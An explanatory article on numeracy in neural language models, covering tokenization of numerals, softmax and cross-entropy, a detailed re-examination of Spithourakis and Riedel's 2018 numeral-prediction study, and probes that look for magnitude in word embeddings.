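# Why neural language models handle numbers poorly, and what numeracy benchmarks show

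## How a language model reads and predicts a number

Numeracy is the ability to read, compare, estimate and produce numbers according to their values. The word usually describes people, but since the late 2010s researchers have also applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and it learns to do this by predicting how existing texts continue. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives "The square root of 4 is" as the start of a sentence whose last word could teach a model some mathematics.

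This procedure has no separate step for quantities, so models process the digits in a sentence in much the same way as its words. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) proposed a simple standard for numeracy: a numerate model should rate it more plausible that John's height is 1.75 metres than 999.999 metres.

They also distinguished numbers from numerals, which everyday speech confuses. A number is a mathematical object with a magnitude, and a numeral is a string of symbols that represents it, so "12", "twelve" and "1.2 × 10^1" are different numerals for the same number. A language model receives only numerals, and experiments are needed to determine whether anything inside it corresponds to the numbers.

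### From text to tokens

Before a model can process a sentence such as "John is 1.75 metres tall", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads or writes one at a time. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Older models had a token for each common word and replaced everything else, including many numerals, with a single "unknown" token. Such numerals are called out-of-vocabulary.

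Most modern tokenizers use some version of byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes step by step. The procedure starts with single characters as tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, merges that pair throughout the text, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent strings end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. The procedure does not use the values of numerals. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), nearly all three-digit multiples of ten have their own token, but many of their neighbours do not. For example, 710 may be a single token while 711 is split into pieces.

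Later developers split numbers more consistently. Some used one token per digit, while others included a token for every string of up to three digits, and this choice affects arithmetic performance. The 1.75 in John's height becomes "1", ".", "7", "5" with single-digit tokens and "1", ".", "75" with multi-digit tokens.

Splitting numbers into tokens can leave neighbouring values with no token in common. Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023), in *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, give the example of two prices, 799 and 800 dollars. A typical subword tokenizer cuts 799 into "79" and "##9" (the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word), and neither piece occurs in 800. Splitting into digits does not help, since 7, 9, 9 and 8, 0, 0 share no token either. With one token for each numeral, the two prices are separate entries in the vocabulary. Numbers that are far apart can also share as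 many tokens as numbers that are close together. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, note that 101 and 200 each differ from 100 by a single token, although 200 is a hundred times further away.

A model can connect two numerals through the tokens they share, but it can also learn similar internal vectors for tokens that look nothing alike. Thawani and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that subword splitting "by construction" prevents a model from accurately capturing how 799 relates to 800.

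### From tokens to probabilities

Each token has a position in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long). The position carries no information about numerical value. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them.

The network then processes the embeddings through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token, a new vector that reflects the token's context. The embedding of "75" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state can differ depending on whether the number is part of a height, a percentage or a street address. In the models that power chatbots, a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. When the model has read "John is", it has not yet read "metres", so the next numeral could just as well be his age. After "John is 1.", a height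 is much more likely.

To predict the next token, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest arrangement, the score $u_w$ of token $w$ is the dot product of the last hidden state with an output vector for that token: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

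Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words, in which scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of a numeral with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For John's height, this is the probability of "1", times that of "." after "1", times that of "75" after "1.". The products for all the values the model might write at that point make up its predictive distribution. At each step, the model can write the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

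Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. The usual one is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct token})$$

The general formula has a term for every token in the vocabulary, but each term is multiplied by 1 if its token actually came next and by 0 otherwise, so only one term remains. Training then adjusts all the network's weights, including the embeddings, to lower the average loss. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat.

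Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. Spithourakis and Riedel explain it as the number of sides on a fair die that would leave you equally uncertain. A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer because it is an average per token. Suppose a model splits "1.75" into "1", "." and "75" and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.04. The overall probability is about 0.036, and the perplexity per token is about 3. A model with a single token for "1.75" and the same overall probability would have a perplexity of about 28. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer.

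### What the loss leaves out

Any order among numeral tokens must come from the training data, that is, from how people use them, because neither the architecture nor the loss specifies that 4 lies between 3 and 5. The model looks up each token's vector by the token's position in the vocabulary and computes scores, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability at the correct position. Suppose someone swapped the tokens "4" and "9" throughout the training data and also swapped their random starting vectors. With the same architecture and loss, training would run exactly as before and produce the same network with those two tokens' vectors exchanged.

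(A numeral of several tokens does bring some structure with it, since the model also receives the order of the digits. But that the leftmost digit counts for most is again something it has to learn.)

The way numbers are used in text carries a good deal of information about their order. The tokens "75" and "76" both follow "John is 1." in sentences about heights, so training pulls their output vectors towards similar hidden states, and the two tend to get similar scores in new sentences as well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied this effect for dates in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and much the same holds for historical years. They proved that a simple embedding model trained on statistics of this form will arrange months in a loop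 and years along a smooth curve, and they found these shapes in large language models too. The arrangement largely survived even when they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained models of 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and on altered copies of that text, then fitted a probe, a small separate model that learns to read a property off the vectors. With the original text, the probe could tell from a numeral's embedding what remainder the number leaves when divided by 2, 5 or 10. Moving sequences of numerals into the wrong texts made the probe much less accurate. Replacing every numeral token with a random draw, while keeping the overall frequencies, reduced its accuracy to chance. This is good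 evidence that this part of the structure depends on how numerals are used in text, but it does not show how models come to represent a number's size, because remainders are not magnitudes.

The loss does not depend on how close a wrong digit is to the correct one. Suppose the correct next digit is 4, and two models each give it a probability of 0.3. Their loss is the same even if one puts the remaining 0.7 on 5 and the other puts it on 9.

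| | Probability of 4 | Remaining probability | Cross-entropy | Average distance from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.7 on 5 | 1.20 nats | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.7 on 9 | 1.20 nats | 3.5 |

Both losses are −ln 0.3, although model B is on average five times as far off. The correction does not depend on distance either, because the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's score is that token's probability. Training therefore pushes down the score of the 9 in model B exactly as hard as that of the 5 in model A. For this reason, some researchers add a penalty that grows with numerical distance, as *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of predictions about household economic behaviour, does in one of its experiments.

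It does not follow that cross-entropy teaches a model the wrong probabilities. The example has one right answer, while training averages over many texts. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token and $q$ the model's, the expected loss is

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p \parallel q)$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the data themselves and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The minimum therefore lies at $q = p$, as the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also notes. Suppose that in texts like the one above the next digit really is 4 in 30% of cases and 5 in the other 70%. Model A is then perfect, with an expected loss of 0.61 nats, the lowest anyone could achieve. Model B gives no probability to 5, so its expected loss is infinite. The tie on a single example disappears once the whole distribution counts.

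With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, then, a loss that ignores distance need not do any harm. What it can affect is how much data the model needs and how a finite model generalises to values it has rarely or never seen. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, worked out the cost in data for an idealised case. Their model writes a number between 0 and 1 as $k$ binary digits, which amounts to choosing one of $2^k$ equal bins, and it learns from $N$ examples. If it can fit any distribution over the bins, its expected squared error against a smooth true density $f$ is approximately

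$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy \;+\; \frac{2^k}{N}$$

More digits shrink the first term because narrower bins follow the curve more closely. They also increase the second term because fewer examples fall in each bin, and a model that treats the bins as unrelated categories learns nothing about one bin from its neighbours. With 16,384 examples, the error on a bell-shaped curve was lowest at about five binary digits, or 32 bins. Going from five digits to ten multiplies the second term by 32.

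Song and Bahri's small network had a clearly lower error than the formula predicts when it had only 1,024 examples and more than nine binary digits, possibly because such networks tend to learn smooth distributions even though the loss does not require them. On standard prediction tasks, networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy to write their answers digit by digit did about as well as networks that output a number directly. This supports using plain cross-entropy, but the evidence comes from small models with a regular digit vocabulary. Song and Bahri suspect that the less regular vocabularies of large language models could make performance worse.

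For other numerals, distance hardly matters. The scientific articles that Spithourakis and Riedel used are full of names such as NGC 6334, an entry in a catalogue of astronomical objects. NGC 6335 is a different object, so predicting it instead is as wrong as predicting any other incorrect number. Citation years, postcodes and telephone numbers work in much the same way. Predictions of these numerals should be judged by whether they match the string, rather than by number-line error (the distance between the predicted and the true value).

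### Four questions about a model's numeracy

To ask whether a model "understands" numbers is to ask at least four things at once:

- Do the model's vectors hold the magnitude of the number?
- Does the model use that information when it answers?
- Is the answer right?
- Does the model give sensible probabilities to all the values it might have written?

A language model's hidden states can encode which of two numbers is larger even when the model answers incorrectly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10^2 or 580 is larger. A probe on the hidden states of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, picked the larger number 96% of the time. The model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and it nearly always named whichever number came second. Even if the model had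 answered more accurately, that would not have proved that it used the information the probe found. As Yuchi and colleagues put it, "Probing reveals representation, not usage". To establish use, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

A model can give right answers about numbers without storing their magnitudes. For example, comparing two whole numbers takes only a rule about strings: the longer numeral is larger, and if the lengths are equal, the first digit that differs decides. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all of the eight leading models tested were perfect at sorting lists and at finding the smallest or largest number. These scores show that current models can compare numbers, but not how they do it.

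A right answer also doesn't guarantee a sensible predictive distribution. Suppose John is 1.75 metres tall, and two models both give "1.75" a probability of 0.6. One spreads the remaining 0.4 over values between 1.70 and 1.80, and the other puts it all on 17.5. If each model writes its most probable numeral, both are correct and get the same accuracy score. If they sample instead, the second will answer 17.5 metres about 40% of the time.

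## 2018: Spithourakis and Riedel test how well language models predict numbers

Before 2018, researchers who built language models often masked numerals or treated them like any other word. In July 2018, at a conference in Melbourne, Spithourakis and Riedel presented what they describe as the first thorough evaluation of language models on numerals. They measured how much probability a model gives to the numeral that comes next in a text, and how far the model's best guess is from the true value.

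### Two earlier papers on clinical records

The study followed two 2016 papers that used about 16,000 patient reports from the London Chest Hospital. In *Numerically Grounded Language Models for Semantic Error Correction*, Spithourakis, Augenstein and Riedel (2016) gave a model the value of each numeral as an extra input beside the token's embedding, with zero for words. The model could then use the size of a measurement even if the numeral was not in its vocabulary. Perplexity over all tokens fell by a third, from 14.96 to 9.91. The values also helped the model correct reports whose wording did not fit the measurements, such as "non dilated" next to a low ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 49% to 55% for these corrections.

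Spithourakis, Petersen and Riedel (2016), in *Clinical Text Prediction with Numerically Grounded Conditional Language Models*, tested the same models as typing aids. The plain model's five suggestions included the next word of the report 25% of the time. Adding the values raised this to 44%, adding the patient's database entry instead raised it to 65%, and adding both raised it to 71%. Oddly, the model trained with values improved from 44% to 67% when the researchers hid the values during the test. When they changed the measurements in one report to fit a healthier or sicker patient, the order of the suggestions stayed the same, but the probability of the whole report changed. They compared three versions of the report, which called the heart "non", "mildly" or "severely" dilated. The "non" version had 86% of the probability when the measurements fitted it and 27% when they fitted "severely".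 They think that the values mostly helped the model learn better during training, and that it relied on them much less afterwards.

Both papers dealt with numbers as inputs. To write a numeral, the models still had to choose from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, which lacked about 40% of the numerals in the records.

### The corpora and the models

For the 2018 study, Spithourakis and Riedel used 16,015 clinical reports from the same hospital and 20,962 paragraphs from scientific articles in 37 fields. They kept only texts that referred to a table, so that the numbers would usually measure something. Numerals are about 4% of the tokens in each corpus, but more than 40% of the distinct tokens in the clinical reports, because a volume such as 138.47 ml may never occur again. The numbers in the scientific paragraphs vary far more in size, with a median of 5 and a maximum of about 10^26 in the training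 set.

Each model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and passes a hidden state to the next step. The hidden states had only 50 entries. The vocabulary held the 1,000 most frequent token types for the clinical corpus and the 5,000 most frequent for the scientific one. Two special tokens replaced everything else, one for unknown words and one for unknown numerals. All the models could read the digits of an unknown numeral in their input, so the study compared how they produced numerals.

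A model whose vocabulary contains neither 1.75 nor 999.999 treats both as "unknown numeral". After "John's height is", it can give some probability to "unknown numeral", but it can't give 1.75 a higher probability than 999.999.

### Ways of producing a numeral

The simplest model used an ordinary softmax over a single vocabulary of words and numerals. A variant added a vector computed from each numeral's digits to that numeral's output vector, so that the vectors for 31 and 32 could reflect their shared digit.

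A hierarchical softmax splits the decision in two. The model computes the probability that the next token is a numeral at all, and then picks the exact token from a separate softmax for that class:

$$p(s) = p(c)\,p(s \mid c)$$

Here $s$ is the token and $c$ is its class, "word" or "numeral". The numeral branch still contains the "unknown numeral" token. But because numerals now have their own branch, a different kind of distribution can replace its softmax, as it does in the remaining models.

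The digit RNN writes a numeral one character at a time, using a small recurrent network that starts from the main network's hidden state. For "2.1" it computes

$$p(\text{2.1}) = p(2)\;p(.\mid 2)\;p(1\mid 2.)\;p(\text{end}\mid 2.1)$$

With ten digits, a decimal point and an end marker, it can write any numeral in the data, so it needs no unknown token.

The mixture of Gaussians puts numbers on a line. Before training the language model, Spithourakis and Riedel fitted some 250 bell curves (Gaussians) to all the numbers in the training data, some wide and some narrow, and then froze their means and widths. The network's only job is to compute from the hidden state a weight $\pi_k$ for each curve, which gives a density over all real values $v$:

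$$q(v) = \sum_k \pi_k\,N(v;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

A continuous density gives every exact value a probability of zero. To get around this, the model treats a numeral as a rounded number. It works out the probability that an underlying value would round to the numeral, and multiplies it by the probability $p(r)$ of writing $r$ decimals, which comes from another small network:

$$p(v,r) = p(r)\,\big[F(v+\varepsilon_r)-F(v-\varepsilon_r)\big], \qquad \varepsilon_r = 0.5\times 10^{-r}$$

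where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of $q$.

This example uses a single bell curve for heights, with a mean of 1.7 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1. The numeral "1.7" stands for heights from 1.65 to 1.75, which is half a standard deviation on either side of the mean and has a probability mass of 0.383. "1.70" stands only for heights from 1.695 to 1.705, which have a mass of 0.040. For the last column of the table, we assume that the model gives a probability of 0.05 to no decimals, 0.05 to one decimal and 0.90 to two.

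| Numeral | Interval it covers | Mass under the curve | Probability of the numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.977 | 0.049 |
| 1.7 | 1.65 to 1.75 | 0.383 | 0.019 |
| 1.70 | 1.695 to 1.705 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| 1.76 | 1.755 to 1.765 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

The numeral "1.76" gets a reasonable probability even if it never occurred in the training data, because the curve covers it. But rounding makes "2" the most probable numeral in this example, since the interval that rounds to "2" takes in nearly the whole curve. This happens even though the model gives two-decimal numerals a 90% probability and the curve is very low at 2 metres.

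Spithourakis and Riedel also built a combination model that averages the probabilities from the hierarchical softmax, the digit RNN and the mixture of Gaussians, using weights it computes at each position.

### Adjusted perplexity

Raw perplexity is not a fair way to compare a model that has an unknown token with one that has none, because predicting that some unknown numeral comes next is much easier than predicting "138.47". If every word of a document were out of vocabulary, a model that always predicted "unknown" would have a perfect perplexity. *A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a sentence about Kanye West in which "unknown" replaces his profession, his wife, his album and its release date.

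The remedy, which Joerg Ueberla proposed in 1994, is to divide the probability of the unknown token equally among all the different items it stands for:

$$p'(s) = \frac{p(\text{unknown})}{|OOV|}$$

where $|OOV|$ is the number of distinct out-of-vocabulary items of that class, and known tokens keep their probability. Each unknown numeral then adds $\log|OOV|$ to the loss. If $\rho$ is the share of numerals in the test set that are unknown, the adjusted perplexity (APP) on numerals is the raw perplexity (PP) times a fixed factor:

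$$APP = PP \times |OOV|^{\rho}$$

For example, if 4,000 distinct unknown numerals make up 40% of all numerals, the factor is 4,000^0.4, or about 28. The two perplexities are equal for a model that can write any numeral.

Spithourakis and Riedel took the set of unknown numerals from the test data. This favours the models with an unknown token, because they divide that token's probability only among numerals that occur in the test data, while the digit RNN and the mixture of Gaussians also assign probability to numerals that never occur there. *Latent Relation Language Models* (2019) avoids this problem by using a character-level model to calculate the probability of each unknown word's spelling.

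### The gains of two and four orders of magnitude

The study's best-known result is that separating numerals from words improves adjusted perplexity on numerals by two orders of magnitude in the clinical data and four in the scientific data. The raw perplexities of the two softmax models, however, hardly differ.

| Model | Clinical, raw | Clinical, adjusted | Scientific, raw | Scientific, adjusted |
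|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.04 | 58,443.72 | 127.12 | 3,505,856.25 |
| Hierarchical softmax | 11.78 | 495.95 | 122.67 | 550.98 |
| Digit RNN | 263.22 | 263.22 | 519.80 | 519.80 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 226.46 | 226.46 | 683.16 | 683.16 |
| Combination | 197.59 | 197.59 | 520.95 | 520.95 |

This is strange, because the adjustment does not depend on the model's probabilities. If two models have the same unknown numerals, their raw perplexities should grow by the same factor. Dividing the adjusted figures by the raw ones shows that the factors were very different:

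| Factor (adjusted ÷ raw) | Softmax | Hierarchical softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Clinical, numerals | 4,854 | 42.1 |
| Clinical, all tokens | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| Scientific, words | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| Scientific, numerals | 27,579 | 4.49 |
| Scientific, all tokens | 2.25 | 1.50 |

A different set of unknown numerals cannot plausibly explain the gap. Even if every numeral in the scientific test set were unknown, a factor of 27,579 would require that many distinct numerals. The test set has only about 36,000 numerals in all, and half of them are 4.5 or less, so many are probably repeats.

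The factors suggest another explanation. On all tokens, the penalty (the logarithm of the factor) is twice as large for the plain softmax as for the hierarchical one. It is 0.733 versus 0.367 in the clinical data, and 0.812 versus 0.406 in the scientific data. In the clinical data, words are 95.7% of tokens and add 0.957 × 0.384 = 0.367 to the plain softmax's penalty. Numerals are 4.3% of tokens and add 0.043 × 8.49 = 0.365. Each class therefore adds about as much as the hierarchical model's entire penalty, and the same is true in the scientific data.

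This would happen if the evaluation of the plain softmax added the penalties for unknown words and unknown numerals together, then applied the whole sum once to the words and again to the numerals. Because numerals are rare, a sum meant for the whole text becomes very large when divided among them alone. Spithourakis and Riedel do not mention scoring the two models differently, and only their evaluation code could confirm the double counting. If both models should have had the hierarchical model's factors, the plain softmax would have an adjusted perplexity on numerals of about 507 in the clinical data and 571 in the scientific data. The gain from separating numerals and words would then be about 2% and 4%, respectively.

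The 2016 results support this. Spithourakis and colleagues reported adjusted perplexities for a plain softmax, using records from the same hospital and a vocabulary of the same size. The factor for numerals was 32, close to the hierarchical model's 42 in 2018 and far below 4,854.

So does a later replication. Demeter and Downey (2019), in *Just Add Functions*, ran the 2018 models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The hierarchical softmax had a perplexity on numbers of 761.4, which is 7% worse than the plain softmax at 709.6. With digit-based vectors it was better than the plain softmax, at 631.5. Their own hierarchical model was 3% better than their plain one on WikiText-2 and 9% better on a larger collection. (In the same replication, the mixture of Gaussians and the digit RNN did worse than either softmax. Demeter and Downey do not mention an adjustment for unknown numerals,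 however, and without one a model that can write any numeral looks worse than it is.)

The evidence for gains from dropping the unknown token is stronger. On the clinical data, the digit RNN and the mixture of Gaussians have roughly half the adjusted perplexity of the hierarchical softmax, and the combination's is 60% lower, even though the adjustment favours the softmax. Results on the scientific data are mixed, with the digit RNN and the combination about 6% better than the hierarchical softmax and the mixture of Gaussians 24% worse.

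### Errors on the number line

Perplexity takes no account of distance, so Spithourakis and Riedel also compared the value $\hat v_i$ of each model's most probable numeral with the true value $v_i$. The mean absolute error (MAE) and mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are

$$MAE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|v_i-\hat v_i|, \qquad MAPE = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i}\left|\frac{v_i-\hat v_i}{v_i}\right|$$

They also reported the median of the absolute errors and of the percentage errors, which a few extreme cases cannot distort.

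To find the most probable numeral, they ranked candidates taken from the numbers in the vocabulary and 100 percentile points of the training data. They wrote each candidate in every format up to three decimal places (four for the scientific data). For comparison, they also reported the error of always guessing the median of the training data.

| | Clinical, MAPE | Clinical, median % error | Scientific, MAPE | Scientific, median % error |
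|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (median) | 426 | 52 | 8,039 | 99 |
| Softmax | 622 | 22 | 1,947 | 81 |
| Hierarchical softmax | 747 | 25 | 1,652 | 80 |
| Digit RNN | 514 | 18 | 1,287 | 52 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 348 | 14 | 590 | 90 |
| Combination | 552 | 18 | 2,333 | 89 |

In the abstract, they credit the mixture of Gaussians with reducing MAPE by 18% on the clinical data and 54% on the scientific data, compared with "the second best strategy". The second best is the digit RNN on the scientific data, but on the clinical data it is the constant guess, which is not a language model. Compared with the digit RNN, the clinical reduction is 32%, the figure given in the abstract of Spithourakis's thesis, *Numeracy of Language Models*.

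The use of MAPE has much to do with why every other language model lost to a constant guess in the clinical data. A guess of 60 when the true value is 1 has an error of 5,900%, while a guess of 1 when the true value is 60 has an error of only 98%. A few overestimates of small numbers can therefore largely determine the average. A model that always wrote "0" would have a MAPE of exactly 100% (ignoring true values of 0, for which the formula is undefined), which is better than every model in the table on both corpora.

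The median percentage errors give a more sensible picture of the clinical data. They range from 14% to 25% for the language models in the table, compared with 52% for the constant guess. The mixture of Gaussians also has the lowest mean absolute error on this data, at 57 compared with 69 for the combination and 120 for the constant guess, so its lead does not depend on MAPE.

The mixture of Gaussians has a less clear record on the scientific data. Its median absolute error is the lowest of the language models, at 2.1 compared with 3.0 or more for the others, but its median percentage error is the highest. Spithourakis and Riedel write that the mixture of Gaussians had the worst median percentage error and conclude that it mainly reduced the larger errors. That fits only the scientific data, since it had the best median percentage error on the clinical data.

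Taking the most probable numeral as the answer may also put the mixture of Gaussians at a disadvantage, because that numeral can be coarsely rounded and some way from the middle of the distribution, as in the example with heights. The mean or median of the density would be a more natural estimate, but neither can be computed for a softmax with an unknown token, because it has no complete distribution.

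### What the models had learned about numerals

Spithourakis and Riedel compared the output vectors of the numerals in the clinical vocabulary. In the plain softmax, all the numerals had similar vectors, including the token for unknown numerals. They argue that because words and numerals share a space in this model, training mostly has to separate numerals as a group from words. In the hierarchical softmax, each numeral was most similar to those close to it in value, and the range of similar neighbours was wider for larger numbers. Years and percentile points such as 25 and 75 were exceptions. In the digit RNN, each digit's vector was most similar to those of the next lower and next higher digits.

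This order must have come from how people use numerals in text. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used probes to test how much information about magnitude such vectors contain. The hierarchical model's more orderly vectors are perhaps a better argument than its perplexity for separating numerals from words.

The probabilities that the models gave to successive values had different shapes:

- The hierarchical softmax produced spikes. It put high probability on some familiar numerals and little on their neighbours.
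- The digit RNN produced a saw-tooth pattern. The numerals 39 and 40 start with different digits, so a model that chooses the first digit before the second can easily give them quite different probabilities.
- The mixture of Gaussians produced smooth curves, with an occasional spike where one of the fixed bell curves was very narrow.

The digit RNN also learned how often each digit comes first in a number. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many real-world datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The model's first-digit frequencies closely matched those in the data, even where the data differed from Benford's law.

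In the clinical reports, the combination model gave most weight to the hierarchical softmax for years, standard drug doses such as 140 micrograms, and fixed expressions such as "4 out of 17 segments". It gave most weight to the digit RNN for two-digit dimensions such as "37 x 37 mm", and to the mixture of Gaussians for continuous measurements such as "stroke volume 46.1 ml". These weights make sense because a year or a standard dose is one of a few familiar numerals, while a volume can take almost any value within a range.

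In the scientific articles, the combination also selected the mixture of Gaussians for star catalogue entries, such as HIP 12961. Spithourakis and Riedel note that this was a mistake, because these numerals are names. Such numerals also make the number-line errors on this corpus less meaningful.

The combination chose well between strategies, but its guesses were less accurate, as measured by MAPE, than those of both the digit RNN and the mixture of Gaussians in each corpus. Spithourakis and Riedel suggest that this is because only one of its three parts takes magnitude into account.

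### After subword vocabularies

Subword vocabularies removed the main problem in the 2018 study, which was numerals missing from the vocabulary. A tokenizer that has every digit as a token can write 138.47 or any other numeral in pieces, so perplexity no longer needs to be adjusted for unknown numerals. Perplexity still depends on the tokenizer, so *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* rescales each model's perplexity to a common tokenization before comparing models.

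Subwords also reduce the need to learn every numeral separately. Demeter and Downey showed how serious this problem was with whole-numeral tokens by training a small LSTM to add one, using pairs of consecutive integers. It learned the training pairs perfectly, but on unseen pairs its perplexity was 99 with 100 integers and 1,021 with 1,000 integers, about the same as guessing at random. Starting from word vectors trained on 6 billion tokens of text lowered these figures to 38 and 463, so the vectors contained some information about order, but far from enough. A model given digits can in principle learn that adding one usually changes only the last digit, but it still has to learn this and what happens after a 9.

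Subword models have the same difficulty as the digit RNN with neighbours such as 1.99 and 2.00, because they also predict the beginning of a numeral before the rest. Splitting numerals also makes calculation harder. Kreitner and colleagues found that leading models in 2025 needed excessive written reasoning for even basic calculations, and that using several tokens for a single number made this worse.

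It also remained unclear how much structure a model needs built in. Researchers tried other real-valued outputs from 2019 onwards, mostly for filling in a number missing from a sentence. Demeter and Downey instead wrote a small formula for each kind of numeral. The formula for years uses the difference from the last year mentioned, since the next one is usually close to it. Combined with an ordinary language model, it cut the perplexity on years from 486 to 247 on WikiText-2. On the much larger WikiText-103, the ordinary model alone reached 173, and adding the formula lowered this to 93. With more text, the ordinary model learned some but not all of what the formulas supplied, so their gain for all numbers together shrank from 40% on the smaller corpus to 28% on the larger one.

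## 2019 to 2021: probes find magnitude in word embeddings

Spithourakis and Riedel's models learned some order among numerals from text, but they were small and trained on two specialised corpora. In 2019, two groups looked for magnitudes in the word embeddings that many language-processing systems then used, such as word2vec and GloVe. These represent each word, and each common numeral such as "75", as a vector based on the words that occur near it in very large collections of text.

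In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings* (2019), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues judged word embeddings inadequate for dealing precisely with numbers. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Wallace, Wang and colleagues found a "surprising degree of numeracy" in these embeddings. The two groups disagree mostly because they measured numeracy differently.

### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether GloVe vectors contain the values of the integers from 0 to 999. They look up the 1,000 vectors and leave them unchanged. They then train a probe on 800 of them, chosen at random, to predict each number's value. The simplest probe is linear:

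$$\hat v = a \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the numeral's vector, and training adjusts only $a$ and $b$. Finally, they apply the probe to the other 200 vectors. If its predictions are close, the vectors must contain information about the numerals' values, because the probe was not trained on these numerals and its only input is their vectors.

A probe can also score highly by learning the task itself, rather than by reading information already in the embeddings. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech, then trained them again after giving every word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and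 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it as a baseline for probes.

Testing a probe on unseen numerals largely prevents it from succeeding by memorisation, since memorising the value of 71 does not help with 72. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by giving each numeral a random vector. For integers up to 999, the typical error was 293, about the same as the error from always guessing the average, 289.

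A probe can also find information that a model did not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet a probe could tell past from present in the models' sentence vectors about 80% of the time, as often as when the training data contained both tenses. Much of this information came from the word embeddings that the models started with. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) therefore recommends intervening on the vectors as well as probing them.

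A low probe score does not prove that embeddings lack numeric information, because the probe may have the wrong form. Earlier probes had been imprecise, but in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe built from sine and cosine waves to recover integers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several large models.

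### Is 3 closer to 4 than to 5?

For their main tests, Naik and colleagues did not train a probe. They compared the vectors of different numerals directly by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If an embedding holds magnitudes precisely, they reasoned, the vector for 3 should be more similar to the vector for 4 than to the one for 5. They tested 11 ready-made embeddings on 2,260 examples of each of three tests.

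| What the test requires | Random vectors | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 is closer to 3 than every other numeral is | 0.04% | 3–18% |
| 4 is closer to 3 than 5 is | 50% | 52–63% |
| 4 is closer to 3 than 1,000,000 is | 49% | 82–96% |

The embeddings could separate small numbers from very large ones, but they were not much better than chance at choosing between the nearest value and the next nearest. Naik and colleagues also trained new embeddings, some only on sentences that contained numbers and some on a general sample, and found no significant difference between the two.

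The high scores on the loosest test are weaker evidence than they look. The test compares each numeral with the one furthest from it in value, which is always the smallest or largest in the set, so nearly all the comparisons involve the same one or two vectors. Anything unusual about those vectors affects the whole score. One GloVe model scored 92% with cosine similarity but 55% with ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

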